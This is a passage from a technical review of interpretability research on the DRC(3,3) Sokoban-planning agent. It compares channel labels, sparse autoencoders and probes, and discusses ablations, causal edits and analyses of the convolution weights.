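In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes on DRC(3,3) and drew more cautious conclusions. They considered it settled that the network represents a plan and acts on it, but found very little evidence of search in the activations. A search compares alternatives, and they found neither several plans at once nor anything that ranked them.

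The difference may come partly from the probes. A direction probe outputs only the highest-scoring direction for each square, so if a box could go either right or down, it leaves out the other route. L1H13 and L1H17 have separate values at the square, which is why both routes were visible in their heat maps.

### The three-way comparison

The 2024 study also contains the only direct comparison of all three methods on DRC(3,3). It began with sparse autoencoders of a type called top-k. If h is the list of 32 hidden-state values at a square, the autoencoder computes

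z = top_k(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

where top_k keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to bring the reconstruction ĥ close to h. The same autoencoder runs at every square, so each feature in z has its own 10×10 heat map, just like a channel.

They considered k values of 4, 8, 12 and 16, autoencoders with 16, 32 or 64 times as many features as channels (512, 1,024 or 2,048 features), and five learning rates, which gives 60 combinations per layer. For each layer, they picked an autoencoder that explained more than 90% of the variance in the activations and whose features looked interpretable on inspection. The one they describe in detail is for the top layer and has k = 8.

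This autoencoder had features for the agent's next move in each direction. Taufeeque and colleagues then noticed that single channels represented the same moves. They scored the features and the channels against the recorded game. For the next-action labels, they also scored a linear probe on all the hidden-state channels. All values are percentages.

| Label | Channel F1 | SAE precision | SAE recall | SAE F1 | Probe F1 |
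|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next move is up | 91.7 | 93.9 | 76.2 | 84.1 | 91.7 |
| Next move is down | 88.8 | 98.0 | 79.1 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| Next move is left | 85.1 | 96.1 | 63.2 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Next move is right | 91.7 | 94.6 | 78.5 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| Targets | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.0 | not tested |
| Boxes and targets still to be solved | 92.8 | 95.3 | 86.6 | 90.7 | not tested |
| Targets that already hold a box | 93.0 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 91.6 | not tested |

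For the four moves, the channels score 5.9 points higher on average than the autoencoder's features, and the probes score 0.9 points higher than the channels. For the three board labels, channels and features score nearly the same. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that, for the action features, the autoencoder made the network harder to interpret.

The autoencoder does worse mainly on recall. For "left", its precision is 96.1%, against 85.5% for the channel, but it misses more than a third of the moves. Someone who wanted to minimize false alarms would prefer the autoencoder's feature here.

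The top-k rule may cause some of the misses. Only eight features can be active at a square, so if eight others have larger values there, the feature for the next move is set to zero. The misses would then occur mostly on busy squares, such as those with a target or several planned moves. Another possibility is that several of the autoencoder's features share the label "left" and each covers some of the cases, so adding them together would restore the recall. A stricter threshold for the autoencoder than for the channels could also explain the pattern. In any of these cases, the gap would result from the autoencoder's setup or scoring and would not be evidence that directions are the wrong thing to look for.

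The autoencoder separates meanings better than the channels do in one respect. The positive and negative values of L2H7 have different meanings, and the autoencoder has a separate feature for each.

### How much the comparison supports

A probe can use all 32 channels, so it should clearly beat any single channel if the information about a move is spread across them. The probe is barely better than the best single channel for "up", "left" and "right". For "down", it scores 3.1 points higher, mostly because its recall is 86.9%, compared with 80.8% for the single channel, so other channels add some information about that move.

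A probe's score shows how much of the label can be read from the activations, not what else a channel contains. The similar scores are therefore not enough to support Taufeeque and colleagues' conclusion that the channels are monosemantic. Their 2025 notes list further content in two of the channels. L2H3, the channel for "right", also responds to future box moves in three directions. L2H17, the target channel, is about +0.75 at targets but −0.3 at the future positions of boxes. A threshold hides such weaker or negative responses, so they barely affect F1.

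The choice of labels also favoured the channels, because all seven describe something that a single channel was already known to represent. Taufeeque and colleagues say that every interpretable feature they found in the autoencoder was also present in a channel, but they judged this by eye, among at least 512 features. A feature spread over several channels might be harder to recognise, especially if its parts have different offsets.

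The comparison also leaves out most of the plan because it covers only the top layer, where the network prepares its next move for the MLP. Sixteen of the 20 box-movement channels are in the two layers below. Taufeeque and colleagues trained autoencoders on those layers as well but published no scores for them. The most useful channels to compare would be those that respond to several things, such as L0H14 and L2H18. It would be evidence for interpreting directions if an autoencoder gave each meaning its own feature, but would strengthen the case for interpreting channels if it reproduced the same mixtures.

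Researchers could compare the methods more fairly by choosing labels in advance, such as "a box will move right from this square within ten moves", and aligning the channels by their offsets. For each label and layer, they would then select the best channel, autoencoder feature and probe on one set of levels and score them on another.

Even if channels clearly did better in this comparison, the result would apply mainly to networks like DRC(3,3). If DRC(3,3) needs only about as many features as it has channels, it gains little from superposition. Elhage and colleagues were trying to explain networks with far more features than neurons, which gain a lot from it.

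A probe can need many channels even if each has a clear meaning of its own, so a probe that uses many channels does not show that a network relies on superposition. In the 2024 study, the probe for box directions reached an F1 of 86.4%, but only 73.1% when limited to at most 63 non-zero weights. The duplicate channels for each direction are a simpler explanation for this drop than a plan spread thinly across the network, because a probe needs many of the duplicates to cover every case.

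### What reading channels added

The 2024 paper concluded that probes and sparse autoencoders were not enough to reverse-engineer the network. The probes gave F1 scores of 72.3% for the agent's directions, 74.2% for the next box and 54.3% for the next target, but they didn't explain how the network builds a route. The probe for whether the agent was walking in a loop scored only 31.0%, so the network probably doesn't represent this behavior.

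Reading single channels made that question easier to study. It required no training, and it separated near moves from distant ones, which the probes' labels had merged. Above all, it gave meaning to the weights. Suppose we want to know how "right" in one layer affects "right" in the next. If each is a single channel, one 3×3 kernel for each gate carries the direct influence, and we can look at its nine weights. If each is a direction across 32 channels, the direct influence on a gate is

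K(u, v) = Σ a_k · W_km(u, v) · b_m

where b describes the direction in the first layer, a describes the one in the next, and the sum covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 kernels. A small error in either direction brings in weights that belong to other features.

Superposition would make this worse. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study weights that connect two features only because the features overlap, not because the connection is useful. They regard such weights as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than on one example. This obstacle is smaller where features line up with channels, as many seem to in DRC(3,3).

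Taufeeque and colleagues also argue in their 2025 paper that the earlier probes were predictive rather than causal. A probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict, whether or not the network uses that channel to choose its moves. For instance, a channel for the agent's moves to the right helps predict a box's moves to the right one square over. But the contrast between predictive and causal is too sharp, because editing activations along the 2024 box probe's directions did change where the agent pushed boxes, though less reliably than editing the path channels. The paper doesn't publish the probes' weights alongside the channel labels, which together would show how much each probe relied on channels outside the plan.

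## Ablating and editing channels

A channel can predict a move almost perfectly without influencing it. The notes on L0H28 and L1H19 suggest that both are delayed copies of other channels that represent downward pushes. If no later computation used such a copy, erasing it would leave every move unchanged, despite its high AUC and F1. A channel can also predict a move because both have a common cause, such as a clear path from a box to a target.

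In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues dealt with this problem in their definition of a causally represented plan, where a plan is a sequence of future moves. Let z_t stand for the network's activations at time t, s_k for a possible board at a later time k, and a_k for the agent's move at that later time. The network causally represents its plan if some simple model m, such as a linear probe, meets two conditions:

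- Prediction: m(z_t, s_k) matches a_k with sufficient accuracy, on average over later times.
- Causality: when someone modifies z_t, the agent's later moves change so that they still match m(z_t, s_k).

For a path channel, m only needs to test whether the channel is high at the square the box or agent will occupy. AUC, F1 and correlation measure only prediction, so testing causality requires ablations or other causal interventions.

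### Removing what a channel remembers

Fixing a channel at zero or at its average removes everything in it, including whatever the network has just computed from the current board. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues used a gentler method, which they call single-step cache ablation. They set the channel's carried-over value to zero, then recomputed the channel from a single observation, using the encoder and the channels they had not ablated. The channel keeps what the network can compute in one step and loses anything built up over several. Its values also stay closer to those that occurred in training.

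They ran the test on medium levels with three sets of channels.

| Channels ablated | Number | Drop in solve rate | Levels still solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% | about 32% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% | about 69% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% | about 45% |

The last column is calculated from the unablated solve rate of 76.6%. The drops are treated as relative to that rate because the same paper gives a drop of 100% for ablations after which the network solved nothing.

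Removing the memory of 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as removing that of the 37 other channels, so the number of channels can't explain the difference. Activation size might explain some of it. If path channels usually have larger values, zeroing them changes the network more, and a control group matched for activity would be fairer than one matched for number.

Even without the memory of its path channels, the network solved about a third of the levels. It may rebuild enough of a plan within the three ticks of each move. The ResNet, which has no memory, still solves 59.4% of medium levels. Some memory may also have survived the ablation, because Taufeeque and colleagues mention resetting the hidden state but not the cell state.

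The 37 other channels include all eight next-action (PNA) channels, but the 10.5% drop doesn't measure how important those eight are. The network computes each move anew, and a PNA channel holds the coming move only at the third tick. The channel carries over a move that the agent has already made, so erasing it has little effect. Erasing what the target channels carry over also has little effect, because every new image shows the targets again. The cache ablation removes memory and leaves current content almost untouched. Testing whether the agent needs its PNA channels would require erasing them at the third tick, just before the MLP reads them.

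The 10.5% drop is still too large to ignore. It may come from the 21 unlabelled channels. L1H3 and L0H5 correlate with the board and movement features as strongly as many path channels do, so they may store part of the plan.

### Editing channels to change the next move

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the labels with causal interventions. They collected 10,000 transitions, each a single move from one board to the next, and changed the channels according to their labels to make the agent take a different move.

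| Edited component | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PNA channels | 99.7 ± 0.2% |
| GNA channels | 98.9 ± 0.4% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1 ± 1.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 ± 2.1% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 ± 2.1% |
| Linear probe for box moves | 82.5 ± 2.5% |
| Linear probe for agent moves | 20.7 ± 0.7% |

The scores tend to be higher for channels closer to the output. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the box channels pass their plan to the agent-movement channels, which feed the GNA channels and then the PNA channels. An edit to a PNA channel comes after almost all of this processing, so the rest of the network can do little to override it. The score of 99.7% is strong evidence that the four PNA labels are right, but it doesn't show how the network chose the move.

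The agent-movement channels are an exception. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the low score of these channels to the test including pushes, because the channels affect the move only when the agent isn't pushing a box. This fits their description of the GNA gates, some of which combine box channels and agent channels. During a push, the unedited box channels could still favour the original move. Scoring the edits separately for pushes and other moves would test this explanation.

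### What counts as a success

An edit succeeds in this test if it can cause any one of the alternative moves. Taufeeque and colleagues took this criterion from their 2024 study, where they called it the best case. There they tried all three alternative directions for a box and counted a success if at least one worked without causing an obvious deadlock. They introduced it because edits often failed when they would have pushed a box against a wall that it would later have to move away from.

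Averaged over all alternatives, the box probe succeeded 49.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% in the best case, and the agent probe succeeded 7.1% of the time, compared with 20.7%.

This is about what three separate attempts would give. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of three succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)³

which is 87% for p = 0.493 and 20% for p = 0.071. There is no published average for the channels. Applying the same formula in reverse to the box channels' 86.3% gives an average of about 48%. The true figure could be anywhere from 29%, if exactly one alternative worked in each successful case, to 86%, if all three did. The table therefore shows that the box channels can nearly always redirect the agent somewhere, but not that they can send it in any chosen direction.

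The criterion also needs a baseline. If an edit only disrupted the network, so that it picked one of the four moves at random, the network would hit a given target a quarter of the time and at least one of three targets 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of the time, which is more than the agent-movement channels achieved. The real baseline should be much lower, because most unsuccessful edits probably leave the original move in place. Edits of the same size to channels with unrelated labels would measure this baseline, but Taufeeque and colleagues report no such control.

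### Why the probes score lower

A probe edit changes all the activations that the probe reads. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues raised the probe's score, p · h, to a chosen value α with the smallest possible change to h:

h_new = h + p · max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖²

where p is the list of the probe's weights, h is the list of activations and ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For example, take a probe with weights 2 and 1 and two channels with values 1 and 3. The score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, and ‖p‖² is 5. Raising the score to 10 means adding the weights once, which gives values of 3 and 4. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

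The best value of α, found by search, was 30 for the box probe and 10 for the agent probe. Lower values often did not change the move, and higher values made the agent act at random.

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues attributed the probes' lower scores to the weight the probes give to spuriously correlated channels. This is plausible because, if only the first channel in the example affects the move, changing the second won't help and may disturb something else that the second channel does.

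The box channels, though, beat the probe by only 3.8 percentage points, and the margins of error overlap. The two tests may also have used different levels. The probe scores in the 2025 table match those from 2024, which came from hard levels, while the 2025 paper uses medium levels unless it states otherwise.

The agent's 32.5-point gap is too large to dismiss in this way, but it could have causes other than spurious correlation. Training penalised the probes for using many weights, which encourages a probe to rely on only one of several channels with the same content. Editing along that probe would leave the other channels still supporting the original move. Displaced channels could cause a similar problem, because the probe edit changes every channel at the same square, whereas an edit based on labels can allow for each channel's offset.

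To separate these explanations, one could remove the probe's weights on channels outside the plan and repeat the edits on the same levels. If spurious correlations caused the low score, it should rise to roughly the score from editing the channels. If it stayed the same, the missing duplicates or the offsets would be a better explanation.

### Edits that reach beyond the next move

A plan counts as causally represented only if an edit also changes the later moves, but the scores above count only one move. In the 2024 experiments, an edit often stopped having an effect once the researchers stopped applying it. On an almost empty level, the agent followed a route for four steps while the researchers imposed it through the box probe. When they stopped, the agent computed a shorter route and took that instead.

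Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that such edits fade because they change only one square, while the activations elsewhere still encode the old plan. The network may instead have dropped a poor route, as a good planner should. Their test on a level with two equally good routes fits this second explanation. Without an edit, the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. After an edit on the first step alone, it kept to the chosen route.

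In 2025, they edited an entire plan. They started the network on a level with a long route of 13 squares and a short one of 7, and wrote most of both routes into its initial hidden state. When both routes were missing the last two squares before the target, the network completed both and chose the long one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short route two, it chose the short one. The network therefore seems to choose the plan that connects first, which in ordinary play is usually the shorter one. This experiment tests the meaning of the channels more thoroughly than changing one move does, but it covers only one level.

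Taufeeque and colleagues also edited a path channel to test whether its negative values mark a blocked route. On a 20×20 level, part of a planned route in L2H9, a long-term channel for pushes to the right, ran into a wall. The channel became negative there, and the network then dropped that part of the plan. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network kept the route and planned to push the box through the wall.

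They repeated the edit on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a planned move lost more than half its activation in one step after a neighbouring square had become negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels. They suggest that the short-term figure is lower because those channels also become negative for other reasons, such as two directions competing at the same square. "Negative means blocked" is therefore a reasonable label for long-term channels but covers only some of the cases in short-term channels.

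### Ablating gates and replacing the MLP

Taufeeque and colleagues also ablated whole components of the ConvLSTM. At the first tick of every move, they replaced one component with its average in all three layers. Ablating the cell state reduced the solve rate by 21.28%, and ablating the forget gate f reduced it by 2.66%. Ablating any one of the gates i, j and o, or the hidden state h, reduced it by 100%.

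These results support their decision to concentrate on i, j, o and h, but the figure for the forget gate averages over all its functions. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the gate helps the GNA channels accumulate the next move, which becomes strong in those channels at the second tick, so an ablation at the first tick may largely miss that function.

The 100% figures are also hard to interpret. The network receives the image again at the second and third ticks, so one might expect it to solve at least a few easy levels without memory. Its complete failure suggests that the averages removed information and also put the network into a state it couldn't recover from.

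Replacing the MLP was more informative, because its 0.8 million parameters could have done much of the computation for choosing a move. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a readout of 135 parameters. For each of the four moves, the readout computes a weighted sum of the top layer's 32 hidden-state values at every square. It then combines the mean of these scores over the board, their maximum and the share that are positive. The total of 135 is consistent with 4 × 32 channel weights, three weights for combining the summaries and one constant for each move.

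The readout chose the same move as the MLP 77.9% of the time on medium levels. The modified network solved 221 of 486 levels that were no larger than ten squares in either dimension, taken from collections made by other people. Most disagreements must have been harmless, perhaps because two moves were equally good or because the network adjusted its plan afterwards. If every disagreement prevented a solution and they occurred independently, the readout would get through 30 moves only about once in 1,800 attempts.

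Besides the 64 levels that exceeded ten squares in both dimensions, the network solved 38 of 203 that exceeded ten in only one. One of the larger levels required 128 thinking steps. In a simple zigzag corridor, the network succeeded on boards up to 15×15 but failed on all larger ones, no matter how many thinking steps it was given. The researchers later raised this limit by scaling up some of the weights.

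The recurrent layers therefore do most of the planning and encode the next move in a form that a very simple readout can use. This fits the description of the PNA channels but doesn't test them individually, because the readout can use all 32 channels.

### The debate over single-unit ablation

None of these experiments shows what happens when a single labelled channel is missing throughout a game. Researchers have mostly run such tests on image classifiers, and they disagree about how to interpret the results. In this literature, a "unit" of a convolutional network is usually a whole channel.

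Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class of image are especially important. They measured a unit's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all the others. They then set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's error increased. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, selectivity and importance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective channels tended to do less damage. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading, though they noted that they had tested selectivity only for classes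 and not for simpler features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that removing one unit hardly affects overall accuracy, but found large effects on individual classes. In a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit reduced accuracy for waterfalls by 50%. More selective units tended to cause larger losses for their most affected class, so the two studies disagree mainly about which measure matters.

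For DRC(3,3), this suggests that the solve rate is the wrong measure for testing one channel. If L1H13 represents pushes to the right, removing it should mainly affect those pushes. The agent might make fewer of them, make them later or take a detour, and still solve the level. A matching experiment would remove each path channel in turn and count the changes in each direction, separately for boxes and the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

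Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raised two objections to ablation. If several units do the same job, removing one may have no effect even when the job is essential. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units, because it removes them after the network has learned to work with them.

They instead changed the training objective to discourage selectivity. In one network, this reduced average selectivity about 2.5-fold with no loss of accuracy, and about 20-fold with a loss of about 2%. Encouraging selectivity made every network they tried less accurate. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a 2020 overview, concludes that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks work.

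That conclusion doesn't directly apply to path channels. Leavitt and Morcos showed that image classifiers can do without selective units, while the Sokoban research is about how one trained network makes its decisions. A network that could have learned a different solution may still rely on its path channels. A similar experiment would be to train a DRC agent with a penalty for keeping each direction in its own channel, and see whether it still learns to plan.

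### Redundant channels and group tests

The objection about redundancy applies strongly to DRC(3,3), which has six channels for pushes to the right. If someone erased L1H13 at a square, the network could restore the information at the next tick, because the kernels connect the channels to one another. A single edit may therefore fade within one move, so an experimenter has to decide whether to repeat it at every tick.

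Taufeeque and colleagues avoided most of this problem by working with groups of channels, but a group result doesn't confirm each label in the group. If only one of the six channels labeled "right" were mislabeled, editing all six would probably still send the box to the right. The cache ablation is even less specific because it treats the 29 combined-path channels the same way as the 30 single-direction channels, so the 57.6% drop doesn't show how much each kind contributes.

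The ablation suggests that the path channels are only partly redundant. Removing a random subset containing 63% of them caused 72% of the full drop. The damage should have been much smaller if the remaining 22 could have taken over. Channels with the same label may be less interchangeable than the label implies, perhaps because they cover different time ranges or help routes grow in different layers.

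Zhou and colleagues used a method between ablating single units and ablating whole groups. For each class, they removed units one at a time, always choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random units made almost no difference. Using this method on the six "right" channels would show how many of them the agent needs and which matter most. Restoring each channel alone, with the other five still ablated, would show whether any of them is enough by itself.

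### Edits outside the network's normal range

An edit can also change behaviour in a way that never occurs in normal play. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this risk is inherent in editing one coordinate at a time. Suppose a network's natural activations for two channels fill a circle of radius r, with one natural state at (r, 0) from the centre and another at (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, at a distance of r√2 (about 1.41r) from the centre, even though each value is ordinary on its own. The same happens for almost any shape except a box whose sides run parallel to the axes.

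For example, the path channels L1H13 and L1H17 are rarely both active at the same box once the plan has settled, because the network has selected a push either right or down. Raising L1H13 without resetting L1H17 leaves two strong plans for the next push.

The same concern applies to ablation, where the best replacement value depends on the channel. Zero is normal for many path channels at squares where no move is due, but would be unusual at the square where L2H25 stays negative for half an episode. Morcos and colleagues found that in networks trained on small photographs, setting channels to zero did less damage than setting them to their average, so averages aren't always the safer choice.

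Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural range harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and pernicious if it activates pathways that the network doesn't normally use. They stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made. Even an extreme edit can show that a channel is able to change the move, but it is much weaker evidence that the network normally uses the channel that way.

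In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often an edit succeeds through an abnormal pathway. They added hidden pathways to four language models and made sure they stayed inactive on every ordinary test sentence. An edit had worked through the wrong mechanism if it produced the expected answer only while the added pathway was switched on.

Measuring the distance between edited and natural activations didn't expose such cases. On a task about pronouns, two standard distance measures had AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46, so edits that worked for the wrong reason were, if anything, closer to natural activations. Edits found by an optimisation method were especially prone to working for the wrong reason. For the added pathways that were easiest to detect, 81% to 100% of these edits' successes on this task came mostly from the added pathway.

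The problem was much rarer in models without added pathways. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on individual units outside their normal range. On one grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful edits did, but only when Liu and Chen prevented the optimisation from using the directions the model normally relies on.

This risk is greater for the probe edits on DRC(3,3) than for the channel edits, because their direction was learned in training and their strength was chosen by searching for the highest success rate. Edits based on labels leave less room for such a search, although Taufeeque and colleagues do not state how large those edits were.

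Liu and Chen's detection method would be easy to apply to this network. One would record the normal range of every later unit over many ordinary moves to the right, then edit the channels for "right" and rerun the network with each later unit forced to stay within its range. If the agent still moved right, the edit probably worked through the usual pathway. The method is less reliable when every unit stays within its normal range but their combination is unusual, as could happen when path channels conflict.

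## Checking channel labels against the convolution weights

Scores and edits test a label on particular boards. The convolution weights are the same on every board, so they provide a separate check. If L1H13 marks the squares from which a box will move right, the kernels that connect "right" channels should copy activity one square to the right, because the box will arrive there and may be pushed right again. They should also copy it one square to the left, because the box may have come from there.

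Taufeeque and colleagues labeled the channels by looking at their activations, so a match between a label and the convolution weights is new evidence for the label. The kernels don't depend on which heat maps someone chose to inspect.

### What a label predicts about a kernel

The position of the important weights depends on the offsets of both channels. Let d_in be the offset of the channel that the kernel reads, d_out the offset of the channel that it feeds, and e a move of one square in the label's direction, all written as (row, column). For "right", e is (0, 1). Relative to the kernel's centre, the two large weights should be at

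- forward extension: d_in − d_out − e
- backward extension: d_in − d_out + e

The first line has a minus sign because activity moves right when each square takes its value from the square on its left. L0H17 and L1H13 both have a computed offset of one square up, so the offsets cancel, and the weights in the kernel between them should be immediately left and right of the centre. L0H9 has no offset, so the weights in the kernel from L0H9 to L1H13 should be in the lower left and lower right corners.

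Each gate channel takes input from 32 hidden-state channels in the layer below and 32 in its own layer, so the whole network has 3 × 4 × 32 × 64 = 24,576 kernels. To decide which kernels to examine, Taufeeque and colleagues ranked the input channels by the largest amount each adds to a gate at any square.

A kernel from a box channel to an agent channel should shift activity from the box's square to the square where the agent stands to push it. The agent pushes a box down from one square above it, so the kernels from L1H17 (box moves down) to L1H18 (agent moves down) should shift activity one square up, and they do.

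The signs of these kernels' weights also fit the labels. L1H17 represents its pushes with negative values, while L1H18 uses positive ones. The weights for the i and o gates are positive, so a negative input makes both gates negative, and their product gives a positive hidden state. The weights for j and f are negative, so the same input opens those gates. The weights at the kernel's lower corners have the opposite sign, which helps L1H18 pick out a single route where several run side by side.

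### Folding the encoder into one kernel

The encoder's channels have no preferred axes, so Taufeeque and colleagues combine both encoder convolutions with the kernels that feed a gate and interpret only the result. They can combine them because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

A one-dimensional example shows the method. If one kernel has weights 1 and 2 and the next has weights 3 and 1, the final output is

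3 · (x₁ + 2x₂) + 1 · (x₂ + 2x₃) = 3x₁ + 7x₂ + 2x₃

A single kernel with weights 3, 7 and 2 does the same job. Two kernels of widths a and b always combine into one of width a + b − 1, so the encoder's two 4×4 kernels make a 7×7 kernel, and adding the gate's 3×3 kernel makes it 9×9:

W_folded = W_gate ∗ W_E2 ∗ W_E1

Here W_E1 and W_E2 are the kernels of the two encoder convolutions. The folded kernel is exact except near the edge of the board, where each convolution pads its input separately.

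After folding, each gate channel has three 9×9 grids of weights, one each for the red, green and blue components of the input image. Agents are green, boxes are brown, targets are red, and the blue component is high only on empty floor. The colours of a folded kernel therefore show which objects affect the gate and from how far away.

### Starting a path

The folded kernels for the o gates of the layer-0 box channels mark squares in a line from each object. The line runs in the channel's direction from a box or the agent, and in the opposite direction from a target. In a "right" channel, for example, a box activates squares to its right, and a target activates squares to its left, from which a box could be pushed right to reach it. The kernel for L0O17 is an exception because it starts lines only at the agent and the boxes.

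This explains why parts of a route are already visible at the first tick, before the recurrent kernels have had time to build a route. A 9×9 kernel is wider than the eight playable squares of a training board, so these segments can start several squares away from the object. They are rough proposals because the kernel only adds contributions and can't make a box's contribution depend on whether the path ahead is clear.

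### Extending a path

The recurrent kernels then lengthen the segments. Taufeeque and colleagues describe two types of kernel. Linear plan-extension kernels continue a route in the same direction, with separate kernels for extending forward from boxes and backward from targets. Turn plan-extension kernels pass activity from a channel for one direction to a channel for another.

One turn kernel can extend a route at either end. In the kernel from "right" to "up", a weight on the left side covers a box that arrives from the left and then goes up, while a weight on the upper side covers a box that goes up first and then right. The turn weights are smaller than the straight ones, so the network tends to continue straight and turns mainly when the straight route stops growing.

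An example with invented weights shows how two segments join. Take a 3×3 patch of open floor in a larger room, with a box at the bottom left and a target at the top right. The encoder has set "right" to 1 at the box and "up" to 1 at the square just below the target. Everything else is 0. Ignoring offsets and gates, let R and U be the values of "right" and "up" at a square, with subscripts for its neighbours:

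R_new = R + 0.6 · (R_left + R_right) + 0.2 · (U_below + U_right)

U_new = U + 0.6 · (U_below + U_above) + 0.2 · (R_left + R_above)

One step gives these values:

| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0 | 0 | Target: R = 0.2, U = 0.6 |
| Middle row | 0 | R = 0.2 | U = 1 |
| Bottom row | Box: R = 1 | R = 0.6, U = 0.2 | U = 0.6 |

The segments now form a complete route of two pushes right and two pushes up. A weaker route (right, up, right, up) has also appeared. If something resets the target's square to 0, a second step raises the two new squares on the first route to 1.32 and the corresponding squares on the second route to 0.44. (In the real network, the tanh functions keep hidden-state values between −1 and 1.) Squares on a connected route raise each other's values from both sides, and the route with fewer turns gains more.

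The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels. These channels copy the boxes' routes and add the agent's walks between them, stopping at boxes and at the agent.

### Stopping at obstacles

The example needed a reset because extension alone doesn't stop at the target. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same overshoot in L1H13. When they applied the forward and backward kernels to a finished route in L0H17, activity also appeared on the squares of the box and the target. The encoder and the layer-0 target channels cancel this extra activity by adding negative amounts to L1H13's o gate at those squares. Similar signals stop routes at walls.

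These signals also make the labels of the target channels more convincing. A channel that represents targets should suppress box movement at its active squares, because a box is usually not pushed again once it reaches a target.

### Pruning a failed path

An extension kernel copies negative values as well as positive ones, so the network can remove a planned route with the same weights that built it. If a square on the route has a value of 0.8 and its neighbour turns to −1, a weight of 0.6 lowers the square to 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. At the next update, the lowered square no longer supports the one behind it.

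Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on the 20×20 level where they edited L2H9. The network was building a route backward from the target, so a segment that extended up the board appeared in the "down" channels. At one junction, the segment could continue up or turn. Because the straight kernels were stronger, it continued up until it hit a wall. It then turned and extended through L2H9 until it hit another wall.

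At that wall, the i gate still supported extension, but the o gate was strongly negative, which made the hidden state negative. Because the route had grown backward from the target, the forward-extension kernels carried the negative value back along it toward the target. This weakened "down" at the junction, a "right" segment replaced it, and the network found a route that connected to the box.

The edits that forced these negative values to be positive show that the values cause pruning, at least in long-term channels, but they don't show which weights carry the values. Setting the extension kernels to zero after the route had hit the wall would test that more directly.

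### Choosing between directions

In the worked example, the bottom middle square ended up with both "right" and "up" active, but a box can leave a square in only one direction at a time. The network resolves such conflicts with a winner-takes-all mechanism. On average, the weights between short-term box channels subtract each direction from the others at the same square. Subtracting half of each value from the other would lower "right" from 1.32 to 1.10 and "up" from 0.44 to −0.22. Repeated updates and the sigmoid gates widen the gap until only one direction remains active.

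Long-term channels are not involved in this competition. The self-reinforcing weights are larger for "down" than for "right". According to Taufeeque and colleagues, this difference breaks the tie on the level with two equally good routes, so the agent settles on pushing the box down first.

The mechanism was tested by setting the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero on a level built to have two equal routes. Normally, one route suppressed the other within the first two steps, but without these kernels both stayed active, as the labels predict.

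However, Taufeeque and colleagues show the test on only one level. The test also removes more than the inhibition, because the kernels between "down" and "right" also contain the turn weights. A more precise test would correct for offsets, zero only the weights that connect the two directions at the same square, and count how often both routes remain on ordinary levels.

### Scaling the weights for larger boards

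The extension account also suggests why the network fails on very large boards. Activity weakens as a route grows, and the original network can't extend a plan beyond about 10 to 15 squares on a 40×40 board. Training didn't require longer plans because the playable area was only 8×8.

Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the kernels that read hidden states by 1.2. The network then solved zigzag corridors on boards up to 25×25, instead of 15×15. It also solved versions of the 20×20 pruning level up to 40×40, although the original network failed at 30×30.

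Small changes in the weights matter because their effects compound with each extension. If each extension passes on 85% of the activity, about 9% (0.85¹⁵) remains after 15 squares. With weights 1.2 times as large, each extension passes on 102%, so the signal no longer fades. With a factor of 1.4, it passes on 119%, which would multiply the signal by nearly 14 over the same distance if nothing limited it. On the 40×40 board with the 1.4 factor, however, the plan became stuck in a loop, the network could no longer prune it, and activity elsewhere changed chaotically at every step.

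Taufeeque and colleagues also tried scaling only the path channels' kernels, and scaling every weight in the network, but neither worked as well. The other channels may therefore contribute something to long plans that the extension account doesn't cover. The experiment supports the diagnosis that plans fade with distance more strongly than it supports the labels of particular channels.

### Training and other networks

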